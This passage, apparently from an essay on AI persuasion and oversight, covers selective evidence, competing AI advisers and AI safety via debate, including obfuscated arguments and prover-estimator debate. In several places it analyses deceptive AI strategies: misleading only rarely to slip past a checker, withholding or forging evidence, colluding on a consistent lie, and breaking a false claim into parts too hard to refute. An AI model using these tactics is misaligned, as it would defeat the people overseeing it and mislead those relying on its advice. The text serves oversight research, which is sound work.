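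This mechanism depends on one system doing most of the reading. An official has more protection if they use separate systems for advice and for searching, or if their own assistant screens what other AIs send. The two systems must still differ enough not to leave out the same things.

### The cost of distrust

Suppose an official asks people who don't use an AI to check all of its important recommendations. If the AI is nearly always right, most of these checks are wasted, and a rival who skips them will act sooner. Rushing predicts that people who distrust very capable AIs will lose out to those who trust them, much as a company slows itself down by placing more restrictions on its staff.

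This is a prediction, and it depends on the consequences of mistakes. A rival who trusts a misleading AI also acts on its bad advice. If the damage appears quickly, competition will favour the careful official, but if it takes ten years or falls on someone else, the careful official will just look slow. The disadvantages of distrust are therefore greatest, relative to its visible benefits, in areas where people get little feedback and most need to be careful.

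A person also has to be careful all the time, whereas an AI with a hidden aim may need to succeed only once or twice. An official who catches 95% of false claims, and meets 20 of them on important decisions, has only a 36% chance of catching them all (0.95^20). In practice, catching one would probably make the official more suspicious of the rest, which gives the AI a reason to mislead rarely and be as useful as possible in between.

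### The sceptic's dilemma

Someone who can't tell an AI's good arguments from its bad ones could ignore them all, but would then lose any true information the AI offers. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, explains why this problem is hard to avoid. It starts from the predictions that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may well not be reliably truthful. If both come true, finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

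Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who learns that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees loses their reason for thinking the room is at 20, but gains no reason to think it is at some other temperature. Similarly, a person who learns that an AI can make any claim sound convincing can no longer count its argument in the claim's favour, but has no new evidence against the claim. The paper predicts that this will affect beliefs formed through argument in general once such AI is common. It adds that persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe.

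Being convinced is strong evidence that a persuader is right only if the persuader succeeds much more often when right than when wrong. The last experiment by Jones and colleagues gives rough figures for both cases. On the final question, every adviser disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. Human advisers won people over in 65% of cases when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, so a person who starts at even odds and is then convinced by a human should be about 66% confident that the human is right. For AI advisers, the figures were 78% and 63%, which justify only about 55% confidence. The AI therefore persuaded people more often, but its success was weaker evidence that it was right. The experiment was too small to establish this difference between humans and AI, though the philosophical argument gives reason to expect it.

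This is a problem for an honest AI too. In the reading example, suppose the AI could be either honest or selective. The honest one has only eight studies and would show them all, whatever they found. The selective one has 20 and shows eight favourable ones if it can. A reader who sees eight favourable studies and knows they came from the honest AI should be 94% confident in the claim. But a reader who thinks the two AIs equally likely should be only 55% confident, because the honest AI would rarely have eight favourable results out of eight, while the selective one can nearly always find eight among its 20. Even a reader who starts out 90% sure that the AI is honest should be only 63% confident in the claim. These readers are reasoning correctly, but the honest AI still can't convince them of something it has good evidence for.

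People who ignore advice can miss useful help. In the same experiment, where all the advisers were right at least half the time, talking to them raised participants' accuracy on the first four questions from 50% to 69%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar concern for society as a whole: even if misinformation rarely changes anyone's views, persuasive AI could spoil some otherwise very useful ways of using AI to help people reason.

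People who distrust one source tend to look for another. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes how people who see human sources as biased or unreliable may turn to AI because it seems more competent or neutral. Doubting politicians and journalists could therefore make someone rely more on a chatbot.

The dilemma would be less severe if people could learn to doubt bad arguments more than good ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. The researchers mapped the persuasion strategies that recur in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and found that learning these strategies can improve people's judgement of claims they know little about, without making them more cynical about true ones. It is less clear that learning them would help against a trusted adviser who presents true evidence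 selectively. Orchinik and Rand also found that their warning caused no significant fall in people's general trust in AI. But their AI always argued for one side of a contested political question, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who had read the warning would still accept good information.

### The case for human vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are much harder to fool than this suggests. In an interview republished in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), he said he had not seen a plausible scenario in which language models made public debate much worse. He added that he knows about misinformation but not much about language models.

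His view rests on research into epistemic vigilance, the checks people run on what others tell them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises this research as showing that people monitor a speaker's competence, motives and track record while listening, and check whether the message fits what they already know. They are especially sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. Campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have mostly failed.

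In the interview, Mercier argues that persuaders have trouble getting people's attention, not producing material. The internet already holds more articles on any topic than anyone will read, so another thousand will make little difference. Someone who wants to spread an opinion piece can hire a writer for a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it costs far more.

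He also thinks demand explains most of the misinformation in circulation. He estimates that fake news makes up at most 3% of the information on social networks, and that most of its readers are political extremists who already agree with it. Clever authors have long written books that mislead by selecting their evidence, and readers have learned not to take a persuasive book as proof.

Mercier accepts that people can change their minds. Many people in Western countries have come to support gay marriage, including some who once opposed it. He says this happened because the subject stayed in the news for years and people kept hearing arguments from their families, friends and colleagues, but few issues can get that much attention.

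Barnes's evolutionary argument against easy manipulation and the political record in the same essay both support the same conclusion. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda were typically one or two percentage points of the vote, although most of the people studied had seen very little of it.

These arguments apply well to large numbers of articles and fake accounts, and they help explain why so many of the influence campaigns that OpenAI detected attracted little interest. They also suggest that people will discount selected evidence when it comes from someone with an obvious interest in the outcome. They are much weaker evidence that people are safe with an assistant they have chosen. The user is already paying attention to the assistant, so the speed at which it makes claims matters again.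 Barnes drew the evolutionary conclusion only for short interactions with people one doesn't trust. Neither argument covers an adviser that has been right for months, controls what its user reads and would be hard to give up.

Mercier concedes part of this. He says that the moral philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive than his books if he could talk to each of his readers. He thought that if AI did become more persuasive than existing material, this kind of personal exchange would probably be why. But he doubted that it would work at scale, because people have little time and also like to discuss what they have read with others, which is hard if the argument was made for them alone. Lack of time is now less of an obstacle, since so many people start conversations with chatbots themselves. An assistant that someone consults every day could also supply the long series of arguments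 that Mercier considers necessary.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may be another reason why mass persuasion usually fails. This is a sensible defence as long as false claims mostly come with weak arguments. It becomes less reliable if an AI can build a strong-looking case for almost anything, and the paper's main finding is that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories.

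### Whether chatbots get past human vigilance

Maynard accepts that human defences usually work, but suggests that chatbots may not set them off. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it. Paying close attention to someone's problem takes time, so it suggests that the person cares. A chatbot's answers are fluent and attentive too, but it can produce them with very little effort, whether or not they are correct. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are real, but users can't infer from them what they could infer from the same features in a person.

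People have learned to ignore claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's boast. According to Maynard, a chatbot is different because its answers look as if they took effort, and it usually has no visible interest in whether the user believes them, whereas a salesperson plainly wants a sale. Since people become vigilant when they notice reasons to doubt, they may accept what a chatbot says because they haven't noticed any. Maynard adds that people may let the chatbot evaluate its own answers, and that training for user satisfaction tends to produce flattery.

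This hypothesis is about AI that is meant to be helpful, and Maynard does not address deliberate manipulation. Some of the puzzle results fit it. People relied heavily on the AI from the first question, and it was more likely to persuade them when its opening message flattered them, although this was only a correlation. If people have working defences that a friendly chatbot doesn't trigger, telling them about its possible motives should also help, as Orchinik and Rand's warning did.

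Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable. The finding that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade is slight evidence against this, though enjoying thought is not the same as being sophisticated.

The hypothesis also allows some optimism, because vigilance is partly learned. People became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they could learn to give less weight to fluent prose. But they would also have to learn what to judge advice by instead, and participants in the puzzle experiments learned little about an adviser's reliability unless someone told them the right answers.

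### The comparison with human advisers

The commenter who compared AI with human technical advisers made a different argument from Mercier's. Human advisers also select evidence, have often earned trust by being right and are risky to ignore. Democracies have coped with them, so the commenter expected AI to cause problems of roughly the same size.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selected evidence, misplaced trust or the harm done by distrust would be ruinous on its own, because governments have long dealt with each of them. It is less convincing about volume, because no human adviser can produce a well-argued case on every subject within seconds. It is weakest when the adviser also controls the counter-evidence. Rushing replied that misaligned human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still did nearly all the important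 thinking themselves. They could also ask what an adviser stood to gain and talk to people who disagreed. An AI that briefs a whole government and summarises the objections to its own advice would remove much of that protection.

Human advisers also tend to have different biases, which may partly cancel out. *Sophistry on steroids?* considers some fears about persuasive AI overblown, but its central worry is that a few powerful actors could dominate the supply of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. If most officials took their advice from two or three companies' models, they would be more likely to err in the same direction.

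By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was narrower than it had first seemed. Rushing had in mind AIs that do every kind of remote work better than people. The commenter mostly thinks about weaker ones, but agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the more capable ones on every question of strategy. The commenter's optimism also depended on decision makers being able to understand the issues, at least with the help of advisers whose job was to argue the other side.

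## When two opposed persuaders inform a listener better than one

Courts hear both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer partly on the theory that people with opposed interests bring out facts that either side alone would hide. The example of the 20 reading studies is a best case for this theory. An AI arguing for the new teaching method has shown the eight favourable studies and withheld the 12 unfavourable ones. A reader who takes the eight at face value is 94% confident that the method works. A second AI, arguing against the method, then produces the other 12.

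An unfavourable study has a 0.3 chance of appearing if the method works and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.6. The reader started at even odds and has now seen all 20 studies:

new odds = 1.4^8 × 0.6^12 ≈ 0.032, or a probability of about 3%.

The reader got the right answer because every study helped one side or the other, so one of the two AIs always had a reason to show it. The second AI was no more neutral than the first, and the reader didn't need to know in advance how many studies existed or how either AI chose what to show.

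### What a rival adds to scepticism

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied persuaders who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. They found that a listener can get all the relevant information from a single biased persuader, without a rival, if the listener thinks strategically, knows which variables matter and understands what the persuader wants.

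In the reading example, such a reader would announce that any study the AI doesn't show will count as unfavourable. The AI then gains nothing by hiding unfavourable studies and hurts its case by hiding favourable ones. It shows all eight favourable studies, the reader counts the other 12 against the method, and the answer is again 3%, even without a rival.

The rule only works if the reader knows how many studies there are. A reader who guesses too low or too high will be misled. Suppose that researchers have run only eight studies, all favourable, and an honest AI shows every one. A reader who believes there are 20 will assume that the other 12 were unfavourable and put the probability that the method works at 3%, when the evidence supports 94%.

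A well-informed rival prevents both mistakes. If unfavourable studies exist, the rival will produce them, so if it produces none, the reader can conclude that none exist. A sceptical reader therefore mainly learns from the rival how much the other side has left out. This also helps with the sceptic's dilemma, because an honest AI can convince a wary reader once an opponent has looked for contrary evidence and found none.

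Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between persuaders is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, but it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the favourable case in *Competition in Persuasion*: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the listener to know it. Two AIs selling rival reading methods don't meet this condition. Each will criticise the other's method, but if the old method is better than both, neither has a reason to say so.

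### Paying two sides to search

In these examples the evidence already exists and the persuaders only choose what to show. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered evidence that someone has to be paid to find, and explained why a decision maker might hire two biased advocates instead of one neutral investigator.

In a simplified version, a minister can cut a programme's budget, raise it or leave it alone. There is a 50% chance that a good reason to cut it exists and, independently, a 50% chance that a good reason to raise it exists. Looking for either reason takes £1,000 worth of work and always succeeds if the reason exists. If both reasons are found, they cancel out and the budget stays the same. The minister can't see how hard anyone is looking, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

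A neutral investigator who earns a fee when the budget stays the same can collect it by doing nothing. One who earns a fee when the budget changes will stop searching after finding a reason to cut it, because looking for a reason to raise it would cost another £1,000 and bring an even chance of finding one and losing the fee. Adjusting the fees doesn't help, because an investigator who always searches both sides does twice the work of one who searches only the better-paid side and can't expect to earn more.

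Now suppose the minister hires one advocate who is paid only if the budget falls and another who is paid only if it rises. Each is paid when there is a reason for its side and none for the other, which happens a quarter of the time. A fee slightly above £4,000 therefore makes the search worthwhile for both. On average the minister pays a little over £2,000, about what the two searches cost, and learns of any reason that exists on either side.

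Dewatripont and Tirole's general result is that two opposed advocates either find more information or cost less than a single unbiased agent when effort is hidden and pay depends only on the decision. This argument for using two advocates is probably weaker for AI than for people, because an AI's searches cost little and a developer can record them. But an AI rewarded in training only for the verdict it obtains has the same incentive as a person paid by results, and it may learn to stop searching at the first piece of evidence that would satisfy the judge.

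### When rivals reveal less

Competition can also make persuaders say less. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each with one drug. For any given patient, each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of being highly effective is above 50%. Each company can either say nothing or let every patient find out whether its drug will work well for them. The companies' shares of all patients are as follows.

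| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1: 20%, company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed how well their drugs work for each patient, because the cautious patients never buy without information. But each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. A company that reveals this information loses the patients for whom its drug works poorly, and those who always buy something choose the rival's drug, whose effects they still don't know. So neither company reveals anything, and patients would have learned more if the companies had colluded.

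If each company can also test its rival's drug, each gains by publishing those results, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome.

From cases like this, Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a general condition. Whatever the others reveal, each persuader acting alone must be able to raise the total information to any higher level that all of them could reach together. If this holds, persuaders who collude can never reveal strictly more than persuaders who compete, whatever their interests. This is because a persuader can add information but can't take any away, and if the persuaders would jointly gain from revealing more, at least one of them would gain individually and could reveal it without the others' help. If the condition fails, competition leaves the listener knowing less when the persuaders have certain interests.

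For AI systems, whether the condition is met depends on what each side can see and talk about. Two AIs that each describe only their own answer are like the drug companies. In the story of the politician and the accused adviser, an AI could defend the adviser using only his record, but it would need to inspect the constituents' emails and the think-tank report to show where those documents came from.

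In another of their examples, two news organisations choose between a quick report based on public information and a slower one with reporting of their own. Weaker reporters take longer, so only the slower report shows readers how good an organisation's staff are. If neither organisation cares much about informing the public, both rush. An embargo that makes both wait reduces the problem. If each can also publish what the other's reporters found, the condition is met and competition can no longer reduce what readers learn.

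The result assumes that producing information takes no money or effort and that the persuaders all act at once. When they take turns, each may keep quiet to avoid provoking the others into revealing something worse for its case. Taking turns may be less harmful in practice. In an experiment reported in a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing persuaders who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

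Adding rival persuaders can help the listener even when each one gives information only about its own proposal. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), such persuaders disclose more as their number grows. They disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many, so the result gives no reason to expect full disclosure from two or three AI companies.

### Competition between misaligned AIs

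In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues applied this kind of theory to companies that offer AI advisers. They asked whether a person can do as well with several AIs that serve other people's interests as with one that serves the person's own. Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies.

A doctor has to choose between drugs A and B, each of which is right for half of the patients. Each drug's maker supplies an AI, and only the AIs can tell which drug is right for a given patient. The doctor scores 10 points for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. The makers care about patients as much as the doctor does, so each maker starts with the doctor's score, but it adds 6 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 6 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

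| Prescription | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Makers' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, correctly | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| B, correctly | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| A, wrongly | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B, wrongly | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Neither maker deserves the doctor's trust. The maker of A scores 6 when a patient wrongly gets A and 4 when a patient correctly gets B. If its AI were the only one available, that AI would recommend A for every patient. The doctor would learn nothing from this but would have no reason to reject the advice, since A is as likely to be right as B. The doctor would average 5, the same as with no advice.

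Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied the lone adviser more generally in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, a user guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the AI knows the answers but is designed to get the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. The AI's advice can close at most half of the gap between the score the user would get without it and a perfect score. When the answers are unrelated, the advice doesn't help at all.

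With two AIs, the doctor can do much better. Each maker first decides how its AI will behave, and the doctor then tries both and chooses one. Suppose the doctor is using the AI from A's maker, which always recommends A. The doctor averages 5, A's maker 11 and B's maker −1. If B's maker switches to an AI that always names the right drug, the doctor will choose that AI, and B's maker will average 10.

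The same thing happens with any arrangement that shortchanges the doctor. The makers' average score always equals the doctor's score, so if the doctor gets less than 10, at least one maker does too, and that maker would gain by offering an honest AI. The market can settle down only when the doctor gets 10. (Economists call such a settled state an equilibrium: no company can do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

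The makers' biases cancel exactly here, but the theorem needs less than that. It requires that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to the user's goal for every action *a* the user might take and every state of the world *y*:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Each U is one company's score and u is the user's. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest remaining error. If suitable weights exist, the user does at most 2ε worse in equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned AI, even without knowing the weights. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

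Collina and colleagues proved three versions of this guarantee. In the first, the user questions all the AIs before each decision, and the guarantee holds if a single perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to the best action. The second allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports their current estimates and usually picks the action that looks best. This user also comes close to the best possible result if the conversations are long enough and the user's information overlaps enough with the AIs'. In the third, which the doctor's example illustrates, the user tries out the AIs and then relies on the best one. This version needs no further assumptions about who knows what.

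Two persuaders with opposed interests also have to respond to each other if they are to inform a listener better than one would. The paper shows this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each ignore the other. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, so the prosecutor can say nothing useful and still expect a conviction every time. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. This group is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits them all because he acquits when the odds are even. He decides correctly in two thirds of cases, which is no better than convicting everyone without a hearing.

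The researchers also tested whether a mixture of misaligned AIs can come close to a person's goals. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios in the role of an ordinary person, then rate them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions, which stood in for imperfect attempts to align an AI with that person. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was more than 70%, but an equally weighted average did worse than the best single version.

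They also calculated equilibria for small markets of up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicted and often did better, and adding a second adviser usually brought a large gain. But the calculations used tables of scores and involved no conversations between people and AIs. The rating tests have a different weakness, because they measure the opinions a model gives when asked, while the theorem is about what companies gain from their users' decisions.

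One argument that the condition holds is that developers all try to serve their users but make different mistakes, which average out over many AIs. By the paper's formula, with ten possible actions, ten states of the world and a tolerated error of 0.1, 415 AIs with independent errors are enough to be 95% sure that the condition holds. Fewer may be enough because the formula is conservative, but only a handful of companies make leading models, and they train them on similar data.

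*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who differ from one another. It finds that a similar guarantee holds for each user if companies can offer different users different AI models. If each company has to give everyone the same AI model, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose that each of two companies gains a little when one user learns the truth, but gains more when another user stays ignorant. Telling one user means telling both, so both companies stay silent. Personalisation therefore allows competition to protect each user in this model, although many people fear that personalised AI could exploit their individual weaknesses.

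That result depends on users who can't be exploited, because both papers assume that users draw correct conclusions from whatever the AIs tell them and know how useful each AI will be to them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their analysis highly stylised. The assumption also leaves out much of the danger from superhuman persuasion, which is that people believe an AI more than its evidence warrants. Without feedback, people in the puzzle experiments followed reliable and unreliable AIs about equally often, so they could hardly have picked the better of two after a trial period.

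### Where competition fails

Forgery does the most direct damage. If the AI arguing for the reading method invents 12 favourable studies and adds them to the eight real ones, a reader who believes all of them goes from 3% back up to 65%, even though the rival has presented all its evidence. The rival can undo this only if it can prove that the studies are fake. Where nobody can check a claim, competition may even encourage lying. In the laboratory market reported in *Trust me* (2022), sellers could lie to buyers about the quality of their products. Competition left both buyers and sellers worse off, although it could in principle have helped buyers by letting them choose the better seller. The paper describes a danger that sellers of poor products feel they must lie more to compete, which makes every seller's message less informative.

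A bias that both sides share is harder to notice because neither side objects to it. Suppose some of the doctor's patients need no drug, and both makers profit from any prescription. Every weighted average of their goals then includes that profit, and neither maker gains by recommending no treatment. Two AIs could also agree to withhold information, but here both sides have a reason to stay silent even without an agreement.

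Consulting more advisers may not solve this. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, models a listener who pays to consult one expert after another. Each expert may be unbiased or biased, and the listener can't tell which, but all the biased experts lean the same way. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an unbiased one, because a satisfied listener stops asking. As a result, having more experts, cheaper consultations or even a larger share of trustworthy experts can leave the listener worse off.

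The two sides may also differ in skill. If the rival in the reading example finds only six of the 12 unfavourable studies, a reader who takes the evidence at face value will be 41% confident in the method. If the rival finds only four, the reader will be 66% confident. The reader's confidence then depends partly on which AI is better at searching. *Information Gatekeepers* reports a laboratory test in which adversaries paid for evidence. Participants gathered more when evidence was cheap for them, and also when it was expensive for their opponent, which would widen such a gap.

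Finally, the listener has to be able to follow the exchange. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no persuader can drown out the others with useless messages, which is a strong assumption about AI systems that make more claims than anyone has time to check. Suppose the AI describes each of its eight favourable studies three times, in different words and citing different sources, and the reader takes them for 24 separate studies. Even after seeing all 12 unfavourable studies, the reader will be 87% confident that the method works. The rival can point out the repetition, but if the first AI denies it, the reader has to work out which of them is right.

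## How a debate between two AI systems is meant to expose false claims

A reader who suspects that 24 studies are really eight can't compare all 276 pairs, but could compare one. If the rival AI has to name two descriptions that it says refer to the same study, the reader can look up those two and see who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, turned this idea into a general procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly.

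### The rules and the premise

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss.

In the original proposal, debate is a way of training AI. A developer has two copies of a model debate a large number of questions, and trains the model to argue more like the winning side. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate. Because people have no time to judge every training debate, another model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the debates. A live debate could follow the same rules, such as one in which a second AI defends the politician's adviser.

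Two AIs in a debate may give the same answer and compete over who explains it best, so neither has to argue for something false. Researchers who test debate often assign one side a false answer to see whether it can win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both are honest, but thought this would make things worse. Nobody can define honesty well enough to reward it directly, so two AIs with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie.

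The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honest answers will win more often and training will favour them. One reason to believe this is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. The researchers tried an informal game in which two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Each player could reveal a single pixel. A player who called a cat a dog might have to explain away a green eye as a blade of grass, and the other player could then ask why there was no green above or below it. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult once everyone knew how to play.

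A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the weather and every other point, along with every reply. But each AI has a reason to attack the weakest part of the other's case, so the one line they follow should be enough to show which case is stronger.

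### A dispute over 1,024 invoices

Suppose a company's 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000. One AI, the claimant, says they add up to £530,000. A second AI, the opponent, says this is wrong. The judge has time to look at only one invoice.

The claimant must state one total for invoices 1 to 512 and another for invoices 513 to 1,024. If these don't add up to £530,000, it loses at once. The true totals are £240,000 and £260,000. The claimant can put the whole £30,000 overstatement in one total by stating £240,000 and £290,000, or split it between both by stating £255,000 and £275,000. But it can't give two correct totals, because they would add up to £500,000.

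The opponent picks a half that it says is wrong. If it picks the second half, which the claimant said totals £290,000, the claimant must divide that sum between invoices 513 to 768 and 769 to 1,024. At least one of the new figures will again be false. Each step halves the number of invoices in dispute, so ten steps reduce 1,024 invoices to one. The claimant has then committed itself to the amount on that invoice, and the judge looks at the invoice and finds a different amount.

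If the total had been right, the claimant could have given correct figures at every step, and the last invoice would have matched whichever halves the opponent picked. So the side telling the truth can always win. The judge checks ten additions and reads one invoice, and ten more steps would cover about a million invoices.

A spot check would work much less well. If the claimant hid the whole £30,000 in one invoice, a judge who picked an invoice at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. The opponent can lead the judge to that invoice because it has added up all the invoices itself.

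The method also needs invoices that the claimant can't forge and a rule that holds the claimant to its earlier figures. An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much such a rule can matter. An image-recognition program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its digit at the start.

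*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a later version of this experiment. As the AIs grew more capable and the judge stayed the same, debate held up better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. But debate barely beat a simpler method that combined the judge's verdicts on several random sets of pixels. The opponent seems to have helped mostly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by narrowing down a dispute as in the invoice example.

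### What ideal debaters could settle

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solution to a sudoku. One AI is enough for these, because the judge can check whatever it produces. It is much harder to check the claim that a player can force a win from some position in the board game Go, because this depends on every reply the opponent might make. But two strong AIs can play the game out from that position, and even a beginner can then count the score.

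Irving and colleagues express this as a formula. The claimant's answer to a question *q* is correct if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, the claimant has a first statement x₁ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₂), the claimant has a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H accepts the answer. They used a standard result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show that debates of this kind can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting collections far too large to list.

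The judge in this theorem is a fast computer program that never makes a mistake and follows fixed rules suited to the problem in question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because they do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result suggests that, with a good enough judge, the AIs' abilities would limit what debate can settle, rather than the judge's own ability to solve problems.

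The judge also has to read very little. In the invoice example, the claimant could write down a running total after every invoice, and the opponent could point to one line that it says is wrong. The judge would then read that line, the line before it and one invoice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much a judge has to read in general. If a calculation has *s* simple steps, the number of binary digits is at most

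log₂ s + 3.

The logarithm is the number of digits needed to identify the disputed step, and the other three digits are that step's two inputs and its result. A calculation of a million steps therefore needs about 23 digits, and one of a trillion steps about 43. They also proved that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* digits if the answer depends on all *n* digits of the input. For an input of a million digits, that is about 20, which they use to illustrate how little human time debate could take.

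These numbers are counts of digits and don't include the effort of understanding them, but a person judging a real argument has to make sense of whole sentences. The claimant may also have to write an enormous transcript, though the judge reads almost none of it. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether real language models behave as the theory predicts.

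### Lies that nobody can locate

The opponent in the invoice example can find the wrong half by adding up the invoices. But sometimes a debater can easily tell that an argument is wrong and still find it very hard to locate the mistake. A physicist can be sure that a 300-page design for a perpetual-motion machine contains a mistake without knowing which page it is on. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater exploits this by breaking a false claim into so many difficult pieces that an honest opponent can't find the flaw.

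The standard example concerns prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Suppose the claimant says that 8,633 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten statements is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. With a number this small, the opponent can find the factor and point to the range that contains it. But there is no known fast way to find the factors of a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can still show that the number is not prime, without revealing a factor. Both AIs then know that one of the ten statements is false, but not which one.

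If the opponent guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right range. The claimant then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and after three rounds the opponent's chance of having picked the right range every time is 1 in 1,000. The judge can't just believe an opponent who says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long argument that is true.

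Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. It undermines the premise of debate because, in this case, the lie is easy to tell and very hard to refute. It also shows why the PSPACE theorem offers less than it seems to, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor, but no real debater has that power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) was a first attempt at a solution. In its procedures, the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even when the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. An AI that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part works, including the parts nobody disputes. This removes much of the appeal of debate, which is that two AIs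 can go straight to the disputed point.

### Replacing accusations with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a person judges what remains. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates were and whether it named the direction of the error correctly.

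A simplified version with one round shows why this helps. Of the prover's ten statements about ranges, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each statement a 90% chance of being true, but gives no chance to the conclusion that all ten are. The prover picks a statement and says that 90% is too low. If the statement is true, the prover gains 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average it gets

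0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains zero on average by saying that 90% is too high. It could gain only if it had information the estimator lacked about which statement is false. In the proof, the estimator can run the prover's strategy as part of its calculations, so the prover can't have such an advantage.

But a dishonest estimator can treat a true argument the same way. It might give each of ten true statements a 90% chance of being true and still deny the conclusion. An honest prover who knows that all ten are true gains only 0.1 by pointing to one, which may not make up for losing the argument about the conclusion. The protocol therefore raises the stakes by a factor called ρ (rho) in every round.

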